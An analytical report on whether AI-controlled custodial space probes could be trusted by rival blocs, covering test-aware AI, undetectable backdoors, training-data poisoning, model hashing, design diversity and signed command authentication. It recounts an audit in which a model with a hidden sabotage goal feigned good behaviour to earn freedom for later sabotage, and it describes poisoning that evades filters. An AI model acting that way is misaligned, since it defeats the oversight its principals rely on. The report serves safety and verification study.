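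Even a very long clean test record can leave a substantial risk of betrayal. If an AI passes a million test scenarios without a disloyal act, statisticians can be 95% confident that it would misbehave in fewer than three scenarios per million. A probe that faced one such decision a century for a million years would make 10,000 decisions, so its chance of betraying the trust could still be as high as 3%. In a fleet that held 4 billion galaxies with one probe each, that could mean betrayals in 120 million galaxies. The estimate also assumes that the test scenarios are typical of what the probe will meet, and that the AI behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

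### When the AI knows that it is a test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution during the test. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the exhaust of cars on the road. Bloc B cannot make a similar check on a probe, because it cannot watch one guard a real galaxy.

AI models can already consider whether they are being tested. During the audit by Treutlein and colleagues, an employee in an invented scenario pressed one of the saboteurs to release another AI system without permission. In its private reasoning, the model wrote that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and considered whether the request was real or a trap. It also wrote that refusing might earn it trust and more freedom for real sabotage later. It then refused, giving the employee's lack of authority as its reason.

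In this conversation, the model's reply made it seem well behaved, and only its private reasoning showed otherwise. Bloc B should therefore insist on seeing how the AI reaches its decisions, although an AI might leave its real reasons out of any text that people can read. Treutlein and colleagues did not test models that behave well whenever they suspect an audit, and they list this as future work.

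Bloc B could make its tests more realistic by running the AI in a simulated galaxy that it cannot distinguish from a real one, so that a disloyal AI might never feel sure the test was over. This probably offers little protection, because such an AI would lose almost nothing by waiting. It could guard a galaxy perfectly for a million years while watching for signs of a tester, and still have billions of years left to serve its principal.

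### Triggers that no one can find

A cryptographic argument shows that some secrets cannot be found by any practical amount of questioning. Suppose a backdoor opens only for one random 128-bit code. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible codes, so an auditor who had tried a trillion every second since the Big Bang would have covered about one in 800 million of them.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove a more general result in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that nobody can feasibly detect by studying the model's answers to chosen inputs. For some simple types of model, the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who can read all of the model's internal numbers. Some backdoors can be detected, as the sleeper-agent detectors show, but Bloc B cannot conclude from a failed search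 that a model has no backdoor.

A mathematical proof could in principle do better than a test, because it covers every possible input. Engineers have proved that some small programs always meet their specifications, including seL4, the core of an operating system, with roughly 10,000 lines of code. They have also proved narrow facts about small neural networks. But a large AI model has billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody has found a way to define loyalty in one mathematically. Even a complete proof would cover only the properties somebody had written down, and it would depend on the hardware working as described.

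Proof is more promising for the simple parts around the AI. Engineers could verify a small program that limits how much rock the factory may process, or that blocks the weapons until it receives an authorised alarm. The AI's loyalty would then matter less, as long as it could not get round the program. But a machine that can copy itself could also build a second factory without the limit, and it would have millions of years to do so.

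### Checking how the AI was made

Because auditors can miss so much in a finished model, Bloc B would also want to know how Bloc A made it. A planted loyalty may leave evidence in the training data. Lamerton and Roger mixed the conversations that taught their model its loyalty into harmless ones, then had another AI rate 100 random samples of the mixture for anything worrying. When an eighth of the data was poisoned, five of the seven worst-rated samples were poisoned. When only about 3% was poisoned, one in three of the worst-rated samples was. These counts are small, but one suspicious sample is enough to start an investigation, and Lamerton and Roger call monitoring the data a primary line of defence.

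A determined builder could need far less poison than that. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes. If a training set held a billion documents, a random check of 100,000 would have only about a 2.5% chance of including one of the 250. A filter could scan every document, but if it wrongly flagged one harmless document in a thousand, investigators would have to sort through a million false alarms. Banerjee and Aarne also describe poisoned data that evades filters even when defenders know exactly what the attack is meant to do.

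Bloc B would need the complete data and a record of every step of the training. To check that the record is genuine, it could repeat the training on its own computers and see whether it got the same model. Today's training runs are not exactly repeatable, and Banerjee and Aarne call for research into runs that outsiders could replicate. They also propose saving a snapshot of the model at each step, but warn that storage would be a serious bottleneck.

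The cost of storing snapshots may matter less to a bloc than to a company, and it is small compared with the cost of taking Mercury apart. A model with a trillion adjustable numbers, stored in two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A million snapshots would fill about 100,000 large hard drives, and several times more if the developers also kept the other records that Banerjee and Aarne list.

With the snapshots, Bloc B would not have to repeat the whole training. It could pick 1% of the steps at random, rerun each from the snapshot before it and check whether it reached the next one. If Bloc A had tampered with k steps, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.99ᵏ, which is 99% for 500 steps but only 1% for a single step. Bloc A must not learn in advance which steps Bloc B will choose. A perfect match would only prove that Bloc A had followed its stated training procedure, so Bloc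 B would still have to check the training data and other inputs for poisoning.

Once both blocs accept a model, they have to make sure the same model goes into space. Engineers do this with a hash, a short number that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing even one digit of the file changes the hash. Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly comparing the hash of the running model with that of the approved one, preferably through a hardware-enforced channel, and requiring several people to authorise any new model.

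A rigged computer on the probe could report the right hash while running a different AI, so Bloc B would want to read the probe's memory with its own equipment. Both blocs would then have to guard the sealed probe until launch. Partners in joint projects on Earth would rarely get such extensive inspection rights. A matching hash also shows only that the launched AI is the one the auditors examined, so it would not reveal a loyalty they missed.

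The probes would have to keep comparing hashes after they landed. Each one could hash every copy it built and destroy any that did not match. This works only if the AI has stopped learning. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a model in training changes constantly, which leaves no fixed hash to compare. A custodian that learned from a million years of experience would have the same problem, and might drift away from its rules even if its builders were honest. The blocs would have to choose between an AI that cannot adapt and one that nobody can check. A frozen AI looks safer for Bloc B, with the joint body's amendments kept in a separate rulebook.

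### One design or ten

Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy AI systems from several developers and use them to check each other's work, so that one compromised developer does not compromise everything. The blocs could do the same with the probes. If each design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, ten independent designs that each guard a tenth of the galaxies have the same expected loss as one shared design, but are far less likely to lose everything.

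| | One shared design | Ten independent designs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one design fails | 1% | 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% |
| Chance of losing exactly a tenth of the galaxies | 0 | 9.1% |
| Chance of losing all of them | 1% | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| Expected loss | 1% | 1% |

Some loss is almost ten times as likely with ten designs as with one, but a total loss is practically impossible. Parties that fear losing everything more than they mind a small loss will prefer ten designs.

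The expected loss is higher if a failed design can attack the others. Let h be the chance that it overruns all the rest. The expected loss with ten designs is then

1 − 0.99 × (1 − 0.01h)⁹,

which comes to 1.9% if h is one in ten, 5.4% if it is one in two and 9.6% if it is certain. At about one in ten, the chance of losing everything is also back to 1%, the same as with a single design. Beyond that point, ten designs are worse than one by both measures.

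Different designs should therefore guard different galaxies. If Millidge is right that defence has a large advantage between galaxies but only a slight one inside them, h would be low for probes in separate galaxies and high for probes in the same one. Even for separate galaxies, h would be above zero, since a rogue design could spend a very long time preparing its attack.

The designs must also fail independently, which may be hard to achieve. All ten might learn from the same public text, so the same 250 poisoned documents could reach every one of them. Banerjee and Aarne describe another route, subliminal learning. A model trained on another model's text can pick up that model's traits, even when the text looks innocent, if both descend from the same base model. Ten designs with a common ancestor could therefore inherit the same loyalty. If 0.3 percentage points of each design's 1% risk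 came from a shared cause, the chance of losing everything would be at least 0.3%, however many designs there were.

Using diverse designs protects less well against a deliberate loyalty than against an accidental flaw. If Bloc A built all ten designs, it could put a hidden loyalty in every one. Diversity protects Bloc B from Bloc A only if people outside Bloc A's control produce some of the designs, using separate data and separate ancestor models.

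The blocs could also combine different designs on each probe. If every probe carried three designs and acted on their majority vote, two would have to fail before the probe misbehaved, which has about a 0.03% chance of happening. But if Bloc A had supplied two of the three, it could control the vote.

With paired controllers, one from each bloc, a wrongful act would require flaws in both, a chance of one in 10,000. The chance that at least one is flawed, and might block a rightful act, is about 2%. Bloc B would probably accept that trade-off because it can read the default rule before launch.

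## Authenticating instructions sent to distant probes

A probe built to follow the joint body's decisions can still act on instructions from someone else. The decision would reach it as a radio or laser signal, and anyone with a powerful enough transmitter could send one. Spacecraft operators already face a small version of this problem.

### How spacecraft check their commands

The two Voyager probes, which left Earth in 1977, cannot check who is commanding them, according to LowEndBox, a web-hosting site. Their main protection is the difficulty of getting a signal that far. NASA's *Engineers Pinpoint Cause of Voyager 1 Issue, Are Working on Solution* describes a 45-hour wait to learn whether a command to Voyager 1 has worked.

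Many spacecraft much closer to Earth are no better protected. *scsp URI and SCSP* (2026), a draft proposal for a new command format, notes that many older, commercial and small satellites still use links without authentication. NASA warns in a software handbook that someone could send harmful commands over such a link, maliciously or by accident.

Newer missions can follow a standard from the Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), whose members include the American, Russian, Chinese and European space agencies. CCSDS's *Space Data Link Security Protocol* (2024) explains the design. In outline, it works like this:

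1. Before launch, the operators load a secret key into the spacecraft and keep a copy at mission control.
2. To send a command, mission control puts the key, the command and a counter through a formula. The result is a short number, the message authentication code.
3. The spacecraft repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key. It obeys only if the codes match and the counter is higher than the last one it accepted.

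The counter stops an enemy from recording a genuine order to fire the engines and replaying it a year later. According to the European Space Agency (ESA), the numbers can also help operators notice that someone else has been sending messages.

Three features of this standard make it unsuitable for Bloc A and Bloc B. The spacecraft holds the same key as mission control, so anyone who reads one probe's memory could command every probe that shares the key. The standard provides no way to prove to a third party who sent a command. It also assumes the agencies trust each other, which CCSDS says "is taken for granted".

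The committee kept the choice of formula separate from the rest of the standard, which is worth copying. It did so because it expects mathematicians to find weaknesses in today's formulas and computers to get faster.

### How the internet changes its most important key

The Domain Name System (DNS), which turns web addresses into numbers that computers can use, has a problem closer to Bloc B's, because machines all over the world must recognise messages from one authority without sharing a secret with it. They do this with digital signatures. The signer makes signatures with a private key and publishes a matching public key, which can only check them. A thief who took apart a probe that held only public keys would learn nothing useful for forging orders.

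The servers that check DNS signatures all rely on one root key. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet addresses, keeps the private half in tamper-resistant devices at two sites in the United States. To use it, staff hold a recorded ceremony at which at least three of a site's seven trusted volunteers must help unlock the equipment. During the pandemic, ICANN had to hold ceremonies with remote-only attendance, so a rule that people must meet in one room may not last a century.

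In October 2026 ICANN changed the root key for only the second time. IANA, the ICANN office that manages the key, gives the schedule in *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 April 2024 | IANA generates the new key |
| 11 January 2025 | IANA publishes it, signed by the old key |
| 10 February 2025 | Servers that have watched it for 30 days begin to trust it |
| 11 October 2026 | The new key takes over signing |
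| 11 January 2027 | Planned date for revoking the old key |
| 22 March 2027 | Planned date for removing it |

The 30-day watch period protects against a brief theft. Someone who issued a false key would have to keep control of the system for over a month before servers trusted it (Hackaday, *This Week In Security*, 2026).

According to ICANN, more than 95% of the servers that report their status had adopted the new key before the change. Four days after the change, ICANN announced that it had gone as planned and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems (JPRS, Japan's domain registry, *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表*, 2026). Branscombe had warned in *Key change* (2026) of trouble where AI-written code had set up its own DNS configuration. An operator can repair a server that missed the change by installing the new key by hand, but nobody can do that for a probe in Andromeda.

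### Signatures that might last

The root key's signatures are safe only as long as nobody can factor very large numbers, and a large quantum computer could do that quickly. Hackaday expects the next major change to bring in an algorithm that resists quantum computers. Probes that have to listen for millions of years would need such an algorithm from the start.

Hash-based signatures are a cautious choice because they rely only on a hash, the kind of formula that the blocs would use to check that the approved AI is the one on the probe. A good hash is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport described the simplest version in 1979:

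1. The signer writes down 256 pairs of secret random numbers and publishes the hash of each number. The probe carries these 512 hashes as the public key.
2. To sign an order, the signer hashes it, which gives a string of 256 zeros and ones.
3. For each digit, the signer reveals one number from the matching pair, the first for a zero and the second for a one.
4. The probe hashes the 256 revealed numbers and compares the results with its list.

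A forger would need numbers that the signer has not revealed. The key is safe for only one order, because each new order reveals more of the numbers. After eight orders, a forger would probably know both numbers in about 254 of the 256 pairs and could sign almost anything.

In August 2024 the American standards agency NIST published a practical hash-based signature scheme, FIPS 205. It arranges a huge number of small keys in a tree of hashes, so the probe needs to store only 32 to 64 bytes. One key can sign about 18 billion billion orders. Each signature takes up 8 to 50 kilobytes, which is large for a web page but negligible for an order that allocates a galaxy.

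The blocs should choose the longest keys available. If an attacker at 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of empty space, spent only the minimum energy needed to erase one bit on each guess, trying every 128-bit key would take less energy than the Sun emits in a billionth of a second. Trying every 256-bit key would take as much energy as converting about 19 million Suns entirely into energy. Real guesses would use far more energy than the minimum, but the minimum falls as the universe cools.

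A flaw in the hash function is a more likely danger than a brute-force search. Ronald Rivest published the hash function MD5 in 1992, and by 2004 researchers had found collisions, which are pairs of different messages with the same hash. SHA-1 appeared in 1995, and researchers found a collision in it in 2017. Nobody can promise that today's hash functions will remain secure for a million years.

One older method does not depend on any limit to computing power. The sender and the probe share two secret random numbers, a and b, and the sender attaches a tag to each order m:

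t = (a × m + b) mod p,

which means the remainder after dividing by a prime number p. Take p = 101, a = 37 and b = 52. Order number 5 gets the tag 35, because 37 × 5 + 52 is 237, which leaves 35 after two lots of 101. An eavesdropper who sees the 5 and the 35 still faces 101 equally likely pairs of a and b, and each gives a different tag for order 6. Even a computer of unlimited power could only guess, with one chance in 101. With a prime 128 bits long, the chance is one in 3 × 10³⁸.

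A second order under the same pair would let the eavesdropper solve for a and b, so every order needs a fresh pair. Pairs for a million orders would fill only 32 megabytes, but each probe would again hold everything a forger needs. The blocs could give each galaxy a different list, but every copy of a probe would inherit its list, and the builder might have kept the list too.

The two methods fail for different reasons, so the probe could require both a hash-based signature and a one-time tag. To forge an instruction, an attacker would then need the list used for the tags and either the private keys or a way to break the hash.

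### Five keys out of nine

If one person held the private key, anyone who stole it would control the galaxies, and an accident could leave nobody able to give orders. Threshold signing spreads the risk. The blocs could appoint nine key holders and have the probes accept any order that five of them sign.

For some kinds of signature, cryptographers can split one private key among all nine holders. They hide the key s in a curve,

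f(x) = s + c₁x + c₂x² + c₃x³ + c₄x⁴,

with the other coefficients chosen at random, and give holder number i the value f(i). Any five points fix the curve and reveal s, while four are consistent with every possible s. Newer protocols let five holders sign together without ever assembling s in one place. Hash-based signatures are much harder to split, so it would be simpler to give the nine holders separate keys and send five signatures. With the smallest signatures in FIPS 205, that takes about 40 kilobytes.

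If an order needs k signatures out of n, a forger must steal k keys, and the authority can no longer issue valid orders once its holders have lost n − k + 1 keys.

| Signatures needed | Thefts needed to forge an order | Losses needed to silence the authority |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 9 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 of 9 | 7 | 3 |
| 9 of 9 | 9 | 1 |

Suppose each of nine keys has a 10% chance of being stolen in a century, independently of the others. The chance that a thief gets five or more in that time is about one in 1,100. Over a thousand years, the chance would rise to 83% if the holders never changed their keys, but would stay below 1% if they replaced them every century. Thefts are rarely independent, though, and a thief who learned how to open one vault might be able to open the rest.

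If each bloc appointed four of the nine key holders and a neutral country appointed the ninth, Bloc A could forge a majority by bribing one person. Engineers could instead program the probes to require that the five signatures include at least two from each bloc. Bloc A would then have to steal two of Bloc B's keys. However, the joint body could no longer command the probes if an accident destroyed three of either bloc's keys, and either bloc could block a command by refusing to sign.

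### Key changes over a million years

When nine new holders take over, five of the old ones would sign the new public keys, as IANA's old key signed its new one. A probe that had missed some changes could catch up if each message carried the whole chain of signed keys. With a change every century for a million years, the chain would have 10,000 links and take up about 400 megabytes.

Old keys stay dangerous after their holders retire. A thief with enough keys from the first century could appoint false successors and forge every later handover. A probe that had heard nothing since launch could not tell this chain of handovers from the real one. Holders should therefore destroy their private keys after each handover. Bloc B cannot verify that Bloc A has done so, but if orders need two signatures from each bloc, Bloc B can prevent such a forgery by destroying its own keys.

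Warnings about stolen keys will often arrive late. If a thief sends a forged order and the key's holders notice three years later, their revocation will travel three years behind it all the way. The probe can allow for this by waiting before it obeys an order. Moving closer to the probe would not help the thief, because the stolen key cannot travel faster than light either. But the probe's motion lengthens the delay. On a probe receding at 0.99c, the revocation would arrive 42 years after the forgery by the probe's clock, so the wait must be at least 14 times as long as the delay it is meant to cover.

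Replay is easier to prevent. Each order should carry a number and the name of the galaxy it concerns, so that nobody can record the award of one galaxy and use it to claim another. Every copy a probe builds must inherit the latest number, or an enemy could replay old orders to it. The probes should accept only the next number. Otherwise a thief could send one forged order with the highest number the counter can hold, and the probes would reject every genuine order after it.

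A broken signature formula is harder to deal with, because the message replacing it must itself be signed. The holders would need to send the replacement while at least one of the old methods was still secure. An order to change how probes check orders is also the most valuable one to forge, so it should require the longest wait and the most signatures.

Two genuine orders can also contradict each other. If the joint body split, each half might have enough keys to award Andromeda to a different bloc. Obeying the first order to arrive would reward haste, and obeying neither would let a small group with stolen keys block any order. Probes already spread through the galaxy might disagree about which order came first if the two arrived from different directions. They would need up to 100,000 years to compare records across a galaxy as wide as the Milky Way.

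### Valid orders from the wrong people

Five valid signatures show that somebody used five keys, but not that the keyholders acted freely or still represent the beneficiaries. Forethought wants its enforcers to take updates from "legitimate authorities", but a probe cannot determine from a signature whether the authority behind it is legitimate.

A government can keep valid credentials after losing most of the country it represents, as China's seat at the United Nations shows. The government of the Republic of China lost the mainland in 1949 and moved to Taiwan, but its diplomats kept the seat, with valid credentials, until the General Assembly gave it to the People's Republic in 1971. A probe that checked only credentials would have kept obeying those diplomats even after 1971.

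One remedy is to write the rules of succession before launch. The agreement might provide that if the joint body dissolves, its powers pass to a named court, and then to another body if the court no longer exists. This would have helped with South West Africa when the League of Nations dissolved. But nobody can list enough successors to cover ten thousand years. Letting outgoing holders choose their successors will work indefinitely, but it also lets a corrupt group appoint its friends forever, through appointments that would all look correct.

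Waiting periods protect better against a short coup. A probe could hold each order for a set time and cancel it if an objection with enough signatures arrives. The journey leaves plenty of time for this, because any order or objection sent from Earth within 25,000 years of launch would reach a probe bound for Andromeda at 0.99c before it landed.

A group that stayed in power would outlast any single waiting period, so the probes could also require repeated approval. For example, ten successive sets of key holders might vote on the same award a century apart, with six approvals needed for it to take effect. If each set had a 20% chance of being under one faction's control, the faction would have about a 0.6% chance of getting its own award approved, while an honest award would pass about 97% of the time. Real factions keep power from one century to the next, so the true odds would be worse.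 The calculation also assumes that honest key holders would all agree over the nine hundred years of voting.

The last option is to let the probe's AI judge whether an order is legitimate. It could follow the news from Earth and refuse an order if a dictator appeared to have taken over the joint body. But a dictator who controlled the transmitters could fake the news. The power to refuse would in effect belong to whoever trained the AI, and an AI with a hidden loyalty could call any unwelcome order illegitimate. Bloc B might accept a narrow version, in which the AI may hold a suspicious order until it receives more signatures but may never choose a different outcome.

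### When no valid order ever comes

Voyager 2 already has a default rule for silence. If no command arrives for long enough, a timer on board switches to the spare receiver in case the main one is broken. In 1978 engineers went too long without sending a routine command, and the timer switched the craft from a working receiver to a faulty spare. The main receiver failed soon after the craft switched back to it, and Voyager 2 has relied on the faulty spare ever since.

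A custodial probe that heard nothing might not know why. The joint body might be deadlocked or no longer exist, or an enemy might be jamming the signal, a threat the CCSDS standard does not cover. Because the universe is expanding, a message sent just before a galaxy passes out of reach can arrive almost arbitrarily late, so the probe can never be sure that nothing is on its way. The blocs would have to choose a date after which silence counts as an answer, and decide what happens then.

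If no order arrives, the simplest choice is for the probes to keep holding the galaxy. Nobody then gains one by sabotaging the transmitter, and the galaxy is still available if an order comes later. But the probes might guard it forever, and nobody would live there. Anyone who wanted galaxies left empty, or preferred that to a rival's success, could get their way by blocking every decision. If the probes also had orders to keep everyone out, they might turn away descendants of the people they were serving.

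The probes could instead divide the space they settle by a preset formula, such as half to each bloc. This guarantees that somebody benefits, but the blocs would have to agree on a division before launch, which custody was meant to avoid. The formula would also be each side's fallback in every later negotiation, so if it gave Bloc A 70%, Bloc A would never accept less. A formula based on present wealth would make today's inequality permanent, which is the main objection in *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*. One based on population at launch would leave out everyone born later.

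A slow formula would do less damage. If the probes gave away 1% of the remaining space every million years, half would still be undivided after 69 million years. A bloc that silenced the transmitter would gain very little for a long time, and a late order could still decide who owns most of the space.

The third possibility is for the probes to **reason out what the beneficiaries would have decided**. This could take account of things that no formula anticipated, such as native life, or a new idea of fairness in the last news from Earth. It is also the hardest option for the AI. In a forum discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of the scenario's writers agreed that making AIs competent enough at philosophy may be very difficult and might not happen by default. If every probe ran the same AI, one mistake in its reasoning would be repeated in every silent galaxy. If the probes ran different AIs,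 one might give Bloc B a galaxy while its neighbour gave it nothing, only because the AIs were designed differently.

The blocs could reduce the uncertainty by testing the AI on thousands of invented histories before launch. But if it usually gave Bloc A about 60% in these trials, both sides would start to treat 60% as what Bloc A gets when talks fail. The AI's reasoning would then affect the negotiations as a formula would, except that Bloc B could not be certain the AI would reach the same answer a million years later.
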